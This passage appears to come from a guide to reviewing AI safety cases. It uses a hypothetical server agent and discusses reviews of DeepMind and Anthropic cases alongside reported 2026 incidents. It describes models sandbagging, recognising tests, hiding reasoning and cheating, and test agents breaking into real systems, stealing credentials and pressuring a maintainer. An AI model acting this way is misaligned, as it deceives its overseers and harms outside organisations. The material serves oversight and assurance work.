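- Argument: Records can leave only over the network, so the main claim holds if all the agent's traffic goes through the monitored gateway and the gateway blocks customer records.
- Routing claim: All the agent's traffic goes through the gateway. The evidence is 200 attempts to connect by other routes, which all failed.
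- Blocking claim: The gateway blocks customer records. The evidence is that testers had the agent send 1,000 invented records, and the gateway stopped every one.

A *defeater* is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a step of the case. For example, the agent might encrypt the records before sending them. The testers sent plain text, so their 1,000 successes provide little evidence about encrypted records. Or the agent might put customer names in an incident report, which an engineer then forwards to a supplier. The routing and blocking claims could then both be true and the main claim false, because the argument doesn't cover this route.

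The developer can answer a defeater by providing new evidence or changing the case. Suppose the testers repeat the experiment with encrypted records and the gateway stops only 940 of 1,000. The developer could make the gateway reject any traffic it cannot read, then test it again. The developer could also narrow the main claim to plain-text records, but the case would then no longer support giving customer data to an agent that can encrypt files.

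### Three lines of argument

Developers of frontier models mostly argue that a system lacks the capability to cause the harm, that its safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, uses all three. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, unknown to Anthropic, is very unlikely. (*Misalignment* means that a model's goals or behaviour conflict with what its developer intended.)

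Arguments that a system is safe because it is unable to cause harm stop applying when a more capable model arrives. Arguments that rely on safeguards can last longer, but only against the kinds of attack that testers have tried. Arguments that rely on trusting the system are the hardest to support by testing, because a model that planned to misbehave only in real use would behave well in the tests.

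Using all three arguments strengthens a case only if they are unlikely to fail together. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. But if the server agent can detect when it is being tested, it might perform below its ability, behave well and leave the monitoring alone until it is running on real servers. All three arguments would then fail for the same reason, and the chance of that could be close to 10%.

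Anthropic's claims also vary in strength. The company considers it only "somewhat likely" that anything would prevent a catastrophe if a model had unknown, pervasive misalignment. Its conclusion about that danger therefore depends mostly on the claim that no such misalignment exists, and a reviewer should spend most of the available time on that claim.

### The order of work

The steps below follow *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and use the server agent as an example. Before starting them, each reviewer should read the case alone and write down any doubts. In the DeepMind review, this first reading turned up many of the problems that the team later analysed in detail.

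1. Fix the claim and the decision it supports. The decision might be whether to give the agent write access to 500 of the company's own servers for four months. The claim should name the harm it rules out and say how large that harm would be.
2. Obtain a description of the system and its surroundings, including the agent's tools, memory, permissions and monitors, and the people who can stop it.
3. Draw up harm pathways independently, and only then read the developer's. Reviewers who see the developer's list first are likely to think of the same dangers and miss the same ones.
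4. Decide how rigorous the case must be. Carmakers base this on severity (how bad the harm could be), exposure (how often and how widely the danger could arise) and controllability (whether anyone could stop the harm once it began). An agent that could crash one test server in office hours needs a modest case. One that could shut down 40 hospitals' servers at night needs a far stronger one.
5. Search every step for defeaters. Two reviewers can take separate branches of the argument and then criticise each other's work.
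6. Weigh the evidence for each claim.
7. Build counter-cases. A *counter-case* is a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. It does not have to show that harm will happen.
8. Record the remaining doubt: which defeaters nobody has answered, how serious they are, who accepted the risk, and what would reopen the question.

To weigh a piece of evidence, a reviewer can ask how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the reviewer is 90% sure that the server agent can be trusted with customer data, and that a trustworthy agent would pass a certain test 95% of the time. If an untrustworthy agent would pass only 5% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 19, from 9:1 to 171:1, and the reviewer's confidence rises to 99.4%. But if an untrustworthy agent would usually recognise the test, and so pass 80% of the time, the same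 result raises confidence only to about 91%.

In practice, reviewers seldom know these probabilities. The team that examined DeepMind's case used the same reasoning but reported its judgements in words, because any numbers would have been too subjective. The two members who did this work found that it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they did not find the results directly useful. Reviewers who are short of time can drop this step first.

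### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for the internal use of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not *scheme*, or covertly pursue goals its developer did not intend, well enough to cause severe harm. The argument had two steps:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth as good as the best humans' and *situational awareness*, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
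- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

The evidence for the second step came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion, take it and hide what it had done. In most of the awareness tests, the model could finish its task only if it realised that it had to change a configuration file. The approach was sensible because it avoided the much harder problem of proving that the model had good goals.

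DeepMind also listed many reasons why its safety case could be wrong. A model might not need much stealth if it worked faster than its overseers, had more opportunities to do harm than a human employee would, or was so good at programming that nobody could follow what it had done. Oversight of AI could be weaker than oversight of staff, especially if reviewers faced large volumes of AI-written code and the company had a financial reason to check less of it. The tests might be too hard or too specific, so a model that failed them might still be capable of simpler kinds of sabotage. The model might also have underperformed because testers failed to draw out its full ability, because it deliberately held back, or because it recognised that it was being tested. Few people had taken the tests for comparison, and DeepMind advised treating their scores with "a pinch of salt". It called some pass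 thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". It still expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months.

It is unclear whether anyone at DeepMind used the case to decide on a release. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but the company's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, so the case may have been a research exercise. The outside reviewers judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which is a little harsh on a research paper, since a research paper does not normally include a log of every hazard. Their criticisms of the tests apply whatever the paper was for.

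### What DeepMind's reviewers found

The team's six members each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on their draft. One member, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop and promote Assurance 2.0, the review method the team used.

The reviewers found problems at the first step. DeepMind's headline claim ruled out severe harm of any kind from a misaligned model, but its argument covered only harm through scheming. DeepMind also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

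Next, the reviewers needed a description of the system. DeepMind had mainly tested the model by itself, so they drew their own diagram of how such a model would work inside a company. The diagram had eleven components, including memory, tools, access controls, monitors and a human approver, and DeepMind's tests covered only the model. But the other components can make up for what the model lacks. A model that cannot work out where it is deployed may read it in its instructions, and software that chains many harmless-looking actions can produce a harmful sequence that no monitor flags.

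The reviewers then drew up their own harm pathways. In one, a model that helps maintain security software makes a small change so that a scanner skips certain files, and a more capable successor exploits the gap months later. In another, a researcher sets up a test environment badly, with a privileged account and open internet access, and the agent inside steals credentials and establishes itself on an outside server. The second pathway requires hacking skill and long-term planning, but the reviewers judged that stealth and situational awareness would be helpful rather than necessary.

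The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 soon made that pathway more credible. A faulty test setup had already put the models online, so they did not need stealth to get out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. The incidents involved unauthorised access, though, not harm on the scale the reviewers had in mind.

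This pathway and the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures challenge the first step of DeepMind's argument, that severe harm requires both abilities. If it does, DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one of them. If one ability is enough, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both. And if ordinary access and a careless colleague can be enough, a model that lacks both could still cause severe harm.

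The reviewers concluded that the case needed a very high standard of evidence because the possible harm was severe, exposure could be wide, and controllability was uncertain. They graded the support for each claim on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
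| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

The evidence gave moderate support to narrow claims about what Gemini 2.5 Pro did on these tests, and weak support to the claims that mattered for deployment. One reason is that many of the awareness tests overlapped. Nine of the eleven checked whether the model would realise it had to edit a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. If each independent test doubled the odds in favour of DeepMind's claim, eleven would multiply the odds by 2,048, but three would multiply them by only 8.

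Two of the five stealth tests provided useful support for DeepMind's claim, and the reviewers thought two others were weak evidence against it. In one of the tests that counted against the claim, models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected.

The team then built three counter-cases:

- The tests cannot establish that the model lacks these abilities. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, the tests were narrow, and a model that did not act on its awareness might still have had it.
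- The case relies on human oversight without describing it. It does not say who reviews the model's work, how fast they can intervene or who can switch it off. People also tire, become used to alerts and come to trust a system that is usually right.
- The case covers only the product. It has no evidence about how DeepMind controls changes, protects its tests from tampering or makes sure that commercial pressure does not weaken oversight.

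None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and the reviewers described the gaps as typical of the field. They also had to reconstruct a lot of material that DeepMind may already have had. With closer contact, they could have sent the case back and asked for the missing system description and harm pathways before spending months on the rest. The server agent's reviewer should do the same if the developer's main claim is vague or the system has no clear boundary.

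### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has had much more contact with the developer it reviews. For each major claim in Anthropic's risk reports, it judges separately whether the information is adequate, whether the reasoning is sound and whether it agrees with the claim. This lets METR accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it, which it has done increasingly often.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down suspicious thoughts, because such penalties could have taught it to hide them. Anthropic first indicated that any such pressure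 was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company found on a second look that it might not have been, and revised its report. METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing staff, but had completed only one interview when it published its review.

METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 might reason about misaligned goals almost by instinct, without writing out its reasoning, and Anthropic's tests could miss this. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model's abilities were limited. The published report also addressed many of METR's earlier objections, and the number of objections fell from 23 to 12 over successive drafts.

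By early 2026, limited ability was a less convincing reason to think a model was safe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. METR again had the unredacted report, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but had two major objections.

METR doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to find misalignment in Opus 4.6. The model could probably tell that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. In its own measurements, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, though it had not used identical methods to look for cheating in the two models. METR was therefore "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals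 from Anthropic's assessment.

METR also objected that Anthropic had very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do. The main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible, but after contacting these five, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

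METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that one of the five people surveyed had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic's summary was inaccurate. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought there was a 40% chance would have given the same answer as someone who thought there was none. Anthropic also stated in the survey that it would use the results to rule a higher risk level in or out, which could have influenced the answers. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, surveying more people and using more neutral wording.

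Anthropic used the survey to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was therefore very low. METR agreed about the risk but found the report's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on the model's months in public use, which had produced no credible reports of the model largely automating any dangerous field of science. In March, METR had similarly said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

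No record of public use exists before release, which is an important limitation for pre-deployment review. If METR had reviewed Opus 4.6 before launch with only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion about automated research.

A clean public record can be misleading. In January 2026, before either review, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a cyber test. Anthropic did not find the incident until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the relevant ones. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The January incident happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement about public use. But it shows that a developer can take months to notice a serious incident, so a reviewer who is told there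 were no incidents should ask how anyone looked for them.

METR's later reviews varied in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only Anthropic's internal report from August and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic shared extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind the published conclusions.

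Unlike DeepMind's reviewers, METR could get mistakes corrected before publication and base its conclusions on private evidence. DeepMind's reviewers worked from public documents, so anyone can repeat their analysis. Both teams found that the developer had concluded more than its tests supported.

### Whether behavioural tests are enough

A behavioural test records what a system does without explaining why. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that such testing alone is not enough for anything beyond "everyday risks". In aviation and similar fields, engineers often have to show that a critical system will fail less than once in a billion uses. The developer would need about 3 billion actions without a failure to show this for the server agent with 95% confidence by testing alone. With 10,000 practice copies each taking 50 actions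 a day, that would take more than 16 years.

Testing to the less demanding target of one harmful action in a million would still take just six days, but the result would apply only if the practice servers presented the same situations as real ones and the agent behaved the same way on both. More testing of the same kind can't establish either condition. Engineers of conventional systems make up for this limit by understanding in detail how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that infeasible for today's AI because developers train it rather than design its inner workings.

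One recommendation is to rely less on the model and more on simple safeguards around it. For example, a small program between an AI agent and the servers it manages could reject any command that would restart more than one server at a time. Engineers can check every line of that program, and its protection doesn't depend on the agent's goals. However, a safeguard must be able to recognise harm. A simple program can count restarts, but deciding whether an incident report misleads its reader takes judgement, so a safeguard against misleading reports would itself need AI that is hard to verify.

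Safety engineers also want evidence about the organisation. DeepMind's reviewers point out that aviation, nuclear power and medical devices never rely on product tests alone, because good results can be worthless if the company is careless. For the server agent, a reviewer could ask:

- Is the version going into use exactly the one the testers examined, and who approved any changes?
- Can the agent edit the code that runs its own safety tests, or the logs that record the results?
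- Who can stop the launch, and have they ever stopped one?
- What did the company change after its last near miss?

Knight Capital would have done badly on questions like these. But organisational evidence has its own weakness, because a company with excellent procedures could still train a model whose goals nobody understands. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, who developed the Carnegie Mellon interview protocol, assess both a system's results and the process that produced it. They do not try to show that a better process leads to better results, which would take long studies across many fields. They call the two kinds of evidence complementary but incomplete.

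The best argument for going ahead with imperfect evidence is that nobody has anything better. If DeepMind's gaps are typical of the field, a rule that every case must meet aviation standards would stop nearly all frontier releases, including many that would do little harm. Some evidence can come only from use. No practice network will reproduce every odd configuration on a company's real servers, and a few months of limited, closely watched work may teach the developer more than another round of tests. Bloomfield and Rushby accept some learning by doing for new technologies when some failures are tolerable, but not when failure would be irreversible or have grave consequences for society.

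This is a reasonable place to draw the line, so the same test results can justify one decision and not another. The server agent's results, together with a simple program that limits restarts and a person watching, could support write access to 500 of the developer's own servers, where a mistake would probably take some engineers an afternoon to fix. Before approving unsupervised access to the servers of 40 hospitals, the reviewer would also need safeguards that work even if the agent misbehaves, proof that the hospitals' staff can stop it in time, and evidence that the developer will keep both in place after the sale.

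## Finding out whether harm could be undone

Giving the server agent write access to 500 of its developer's own servers seemed acceptable partly because engineers could probably fix a mistake in an afternoon. The reviewer should check that assumption. Suppose it takes 40 minutes to restore one server from a backup, and the team can restore five at a time. In a four-hour afternoon they could restore 30 servers, but restoring all 500 would take almost three days, working around the clock.

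*Reversibility* is how far, how fast and at what cost people can undo an action, a release or a harm. A developer that promises "we can roll it back" may mean only one of these: that engineers can restore a deleted file, that the company can withdraw the agent, or that customers will end up no worse off than before.

### Actions, releases and harms

| Example | Can anyone undo the action? | Can the developer withdraw the release? | Can anyone repair the harm? |
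|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database that has a separate backup | Yes, except for changes made since the last backup | Yes, if the developer can cut off the agent's access | Partly, because customers may have lost a day's business |
| A developer publishes a model's weights | No, once somebody has downloaded them | No | It depends on what people do with the model |
| An agent posts a secret online | No, because anyone who read it still knows it | Yes, but that does not make the secret safe again | A firm can change a leaked password, but a patient cannot change a leaked diagnosis |

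In April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the company and its customers then had a 30-hour outage. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* adds that the cloud provider, Railway, let a single command delete both without asking for confirmation.

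Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data. Days later Railway restored it, apparently in full, Tom's Hardware reported, and broadened a policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. The deletion was therefore reversible, but PocketOS depended on Railway to reverse it. The recovery also did not undo the 30 hours that PocketOS's customers had lost.

The server agent's inventory lists backups among the things the agent cannot change. The reviewer should ask someone to test this by trying to delete a practice backup with the agent's permissions.

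### Follow-up questions

If a developer says it can undo a harm, the reviewer should ask for details. The answers below are invented for one of the server agent's customers.

| Question | Answer that is too vague | Answer a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| How long before someone notices? | "We monitor continuously." | In the last drill, an alert sounded 11 minutes after the agent deleted a practice database. |
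| How long does it take to stop? | "There is an off switch." | Four minutes for all 50 copies, including jobs already under way. |
| Who can stop it? | "The operations team." | Any of 12 engineers, day or night, without a manager's approval. |
| Has anyone rehearsed the rollback? | "We have backups." | Staff restored 30 servers on 3 November, in just under four hours. |
| What remains afterwards? | "Nothing." | Up to an hour of lost data, and any messages the agent has already sent. |
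| Who bears the cost? | "The contract covers it." | The developer pays for restoring the servers, and the customer bears its own lost sales. |

Slow detection can do more damage than a slow off switch. The server agent's 200,000 copies take 10 million actions a day, or about 7,000 a minute. Suppose a faulty update makes one action in 100 delete a file that the customer needed. If engineers take four hours to notice and 20 minutes to stop the copies, they will have about 18,000 files to restore. If they could stop the copies in two minutes, they would still have nearly 17,000. If they noticed within an hour, they would have fewer than 6,000, even with the 20-minute shutdown.

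Slow detection can also make backups useless. If a firm keeps its nightly backups for 30 days, and the agent corrupts a customer list for 45 days before anyone notices, every remaining backup contains the corrupted list. The reviewer should therefore compare how long the firm keeps its backups with the longest it has taken to discover a past problem.

### The incidents of summer 2026

During cyber tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents acted against real people and organisations. These incidents are good evidence of how long it can take to detect and repair the harm.

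OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the answers to a test. They took solutions from a production database, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they also got into four accounts on other services. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI's technical report dates the company's first alert to 19 July and its first evidence of a link to the breach to 20 July. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks.

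Much of the technical damage was repairable. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials before OpenAI contacted it about them. On its own systems, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected computers and storage. Stopping the models took more than one attempt. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the breach, but six days later they found another version still available and shut that down too.

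The agents seem to have destroyed very little. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's account of the incident, as saying that the agent only simulated its destructive commands to the cloud service. That is reassuring about this agent, but Hugging Face was relying on restraint that nobody had planned for. A company can replace a stolen password to keep out whoever has the old one, but it cannot take back data that someone has already copied.

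Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for longer. The earliest of the three it disclosed in July dated from April, and staff found the incidents only because OpenAI's announcement prompted them to search their records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything either. In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems.

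When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it was still helping two of the organisations with repairs and trying to reach the third. An organisation that does not know about a break-in cannot change its passwords, so the three months before discovery were part of the harm.

AISI caught its own incident much sooner. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber test. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

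These actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On 28 July, a security alert led staff to the problem, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It then worked with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. The clean-up mattered because one agent had left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so stopping an agent may not stop the effects of what it has left on other people's systems.

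AISI points out that its testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the agents did not escape from a sealed environment. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI disclosed two further escapes on the same day, including one in which a model broke into a real website.

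All of this happened during testing, before any pre-release review. The main OpenAI model would not have had such a review, because it was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Even a model due for release might have looked safer to its reviewers than it did in these tests, which ran with some safeguards switched off. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did.

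Newer models may behave better, but developers cannot rely on that yet. When Anthropic reran the software-package scenario in a simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates the company found concerning. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave on the real internet.

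Reviewers should treat a dangerous test as a deployment. Before the first run, they should ask who is watching, how quickly they can stop every agent, and how they would find and contact an outsider whose systems the agents had entered.

### What counts as irreversible

Official texts and company policies define irreversible harm in different ways, so a developer can meet one definition and fail another.

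In the EU Code of Practice, a risk is "difficult or impossible to reverse" if it would create lasting changes that are permanent or need "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate". Damage to one firm's servers that could be repaired in a day would presumably not qualify, but the same damage at 4,000 firms might, even if each repair was routine.

Under Article 7 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission must consider how easily people could correct or reverse a system's outcome when it decides whether to add a use to the list of high-risk systems. The Commission cannot treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible, so a developer cannot argue that an injury is easily reversible because a court could later award compensation.

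The condition in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable" is broader than a test of reversibility, because a reversible harm can meet it by being instantaneous. A sudden, severe outage could qualify even if engineers could repair everything within a week. The EU code treats speed as a separate characteristic, which makes it easier for a reviewer to see whether the concern is the harm's speed or its permanence.

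Suppose the server agent corrupts a hospital's appointment records. Staff restore them by evening, but a cancer patient misses a scan and starts treatment three weeks late. The repair took no extraordinary effort, so under the EU code a developer could reasonably describe a single incident like this as easy to reverse. The AI Act's test would rule that description out if the delay harmed the patient's health. OpenAI's criterion would probably not apply, because it concerns harm on a much larger scale.

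The EU code also defines a serious incident as "resolved" once the developer has taken corrective measures to remedy the harm, "if possible", and to deal with the related risks. A company could therefore truthfully report that it has resolved every incident even if some victims will never recover what they lost. The reviewer should ask what harm remains from each incident.

### Canada's questionnaire

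Canadian federal departments have to score reversibility numerically. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in the version dated 28 May 2026, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of 169, determines a project's impact level. Projects that score 25% or less are at Level I (little or no impact), those above 25% and up to 50% are at Level II (moderate), those above 50% and up to 75% are at Level III (high), and those above 75% are at Level IV (very high).

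One of the risk questions is "Are the impacts resulting from the decision reversible?" In version 0.10.0 of the form, answering "Reversible" adds 1 point. Completed forms show points only for the chosen answer, but no single answer in the two published assessments discussed below adds more than 4. If "irreversible" added 4, changing the answer from best to worst would add 3 points, less than 2% of the total. A separate question about how long the effects will last could add a little more.

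An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page distinguished the four levels by reversibility and expected duration. The current page lists these alongside other factors, such as the context and the type of data, which is closer to how the scoring works. On both published forms, a system gets 4 points for connecting to other IT systems and 1 point for having reversible effects.

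A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score, which can lower the project's level. Suppose a project has 90 of 169 risk points, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the project drops to Level II. With fewer than 62, it stays at Level III.

One mitigation point can therefore change the level of any project with a raw risk score between about 51% and 59%. At Level II, a system may make decisions without direct human involvement, while higher levels require more human involvement. The 62nd point could come from consulting colleagues elsewhere in the federal government, which doesn't help a citizen reverse a bad decision. Questions about an appeals process, human override and a log of overrides together add 5 points in version 0.10.0, so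 a department could in theory answer no to all three and still reach 62. The government's directive on automated decisions separately requires recourse, so a project without any would break that rule but could still receive the deduction.

The instructions for unknown answers are a bigger weakness. Officials who do not know an answer must choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the project gets no credit for a safeguard that nobody can confirm. But for risk questions it can understate the risk. An official who does not know whether a decision is reversible would choose "Reversible", presumably the lowest-scoring answer.

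Suppose a project scores 80 risk points, or 47%, with five unknown answers. If the true answers would each have added 3 more points, the correct score is 95, or 56%, and the project belongs at Level III instead of Level II. The rule makes some sense at the start of the design phase, when officials cannot know much because the system does not exist yet. They must complete the form again before the system goes into use, and by then they should know more. A reviewer can avoid the problem by calculating the total twice, first with every unknown risk answer at its lowest value and then with every one at its highest. If the two totals fall on different levels, the department needs to find the answers before it relies on either.

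The written reasons on a form are often more informative than its score. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a system that sorts requests to recalculate unemployment benefits, so that officials can close the ones where recalculating would make no difference. The department answered that the effects were reversible and brief, but its explanation describes reducing the backlog and freeing up officers, and doesn't mention how anyone would reverse a mistake.

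Elsewhere on the form, the department says the worst case is that the system marks a claim as "no change" when the claimant should receive more. Officers make random checks and would recalculate the claim if the claimant got in touch. The mistake is therefore reversible if somebody notices it, but claimants who do not know they are owed more have little reason to ask.

*Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), gives better reasons for the same answer. It concerns tools that sort work permit applications and can approve an applicant's eligibility. The department notes that the tools do not make or recommend refusals, and that refused applicants have 90 days to reapply and can go to court. It also acknowledges that some effects of a decision may last longer than a few months. This is a reasonable case that people can reverse the decision, though a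 successful second application would not bring back a job the applicant lost while waiting.

### Keeping harm reversible

Before any harm happens, a developer can make it easier to undo. Five measures are common, and each protects against only some kinds of harm.

*Staged release* means opening access in steps, with checks between them. Like the starting cap of 20,000 copies, it limits how much damage there is to repair. It works less well for harms that take longer than a stage to appear. Withdrawal also becomes harder as customers come to depend on the system. After a year with the server agent, a hospital may have moved its night-shift engineers to other jobs. The developer could still switch the agent off in four minutes, but nobody would be there to run the servers. The reviewer should ask customers to work without the agent for a day now and then, and to record what goes wrong.

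*Limited permissions* prevent an agent from taking some harmful actions. PocketOS's agent could reach the live database because its access token had broad permissions, so a narrower token could have confined the mistake to the test version. An agent with read-only access cannot delete anything, but it can still disclose what it reads, and a disclosure is harder to undo than most deletions.

*Approval before irreversible actions* has a person check the agent's most dangerous commands before they run. An engineer at each of the server agent's customers can check about 25 actions a day, which is enough only if someone has correctly identified which actions are irreversible. Wiping a disk is obviously irreversible, but deleting an old log can look harmless even when the log is the only record of a break-in.

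A delay can help where approval fails, because nobody has to identify the dangerous actions in advance. If the cloud provider waits 48 hours before permanently erasing anything the agent deletes, staff can reverse any deletion in that time. But a file deleted at six on Friday evening will be gone by six on Sunday evening, before most staff are back at work. Delays also don't help with messages, payments and other actions that take effect outside the firm immediately.

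Backups can restore data to an earlier state. With nightly backups, a firm can lose up to a day of changes, so a hospital might need backups every few minutes. Backups should be stored where the agent cannot reach them, as the PocketOS incident showed. Restoring a database does not cancel orders a business sent while the data was wrong, so staff will also need a list of what the agent did during that time.

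Withholding the weights lets the developer switch a model off, close a user's account or add a safeguard later. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could encrypt its research prototype and restrict access to it, which would not have worked if outsiders had downloaded copies. This control lasts only until someone steals or leaks the weights. The developer also cannot recall anything the model has already produced, such as working attack software that a user has saved.

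### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently gives up most of these measures. It can ask hosting sites to remove the files, but people who have downloaded them can keep and share their copies. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. It can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, but that training can be largely undone. Before OpenAI released one of its open models, its researchers reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero.

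Many open models may never cause serious harm, and publishing their weights has benefits that a reviewer should count. Researchers can examine and retrain an open model without the developer's permission. The sandbagging exercise by AISI and its partners, for example, used variants of Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights Meta had published. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building, and can keep using the exact version its reviewer tested. Competition from open models may also reduce prices and make it harder for a few companies to control access to the technology.

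Open models can help defenders too. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the July breach, Hugging Face's staff were already using open-source models to reconstruct what had happened. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, argued in OpenAI's announcement that safety depends on open collaboration and broad access to AI for "every defender, everywhere". He has an interest in that conclusion because Hugging Face's business is built on sharing models, but his company's use of them after the breach is some evidence for it. Attackers get the same access, though, and if they turn out to gain more than defenders do, nobody can reverse the decision to release a model openly.

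A developer can reduce this risk by offering a model through its own service for some months before publishing the weights. If customers or outside testers find a serious problem in that time, the developer can still withdraw the model. Suppose the server agent's developer plans to publish the underlying model after six months of sales. The developer would learn a lot in those months about accidents in ordinary use, but little about what people could do after retraining the model, because customers of a hosted service cannot change the weights. To learn that, the developer would have to run a retraining test like OpenAI's before publication.

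## Where reviewers cannot check the developer's answers

The server agent's developer has now answered all the reviewer's questions. The developer says that release candidate 4 failed all 60 attempts to take over a practice network, that nobody trained it to attack, and that engineers can stop a customer's 50 copies within four minutes. A reviewer with a remote connection to the model can repeat the 60 attempts but must take the developer's word for the rest, including whether release candidate 4 is the version customers will receive.

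### Six answers that outsiders take on trust

| The developer's answer | What an outsider can see | Access that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "Customers get the version you tested." | Two connections that seem to behave alike | The weights, instructions and tool settings of both versions |
| "Training never taught it to hide its plans." | The finished model | Training records, and the staff who ran the training |
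| "We use it internally only for repairs." | A description written by the company | Usage logs, and interviews with the engineers |
| "Each customer runs 50 copies, and none can touch the backups." | A policy document | Live lists of permissions, and records of computing use |
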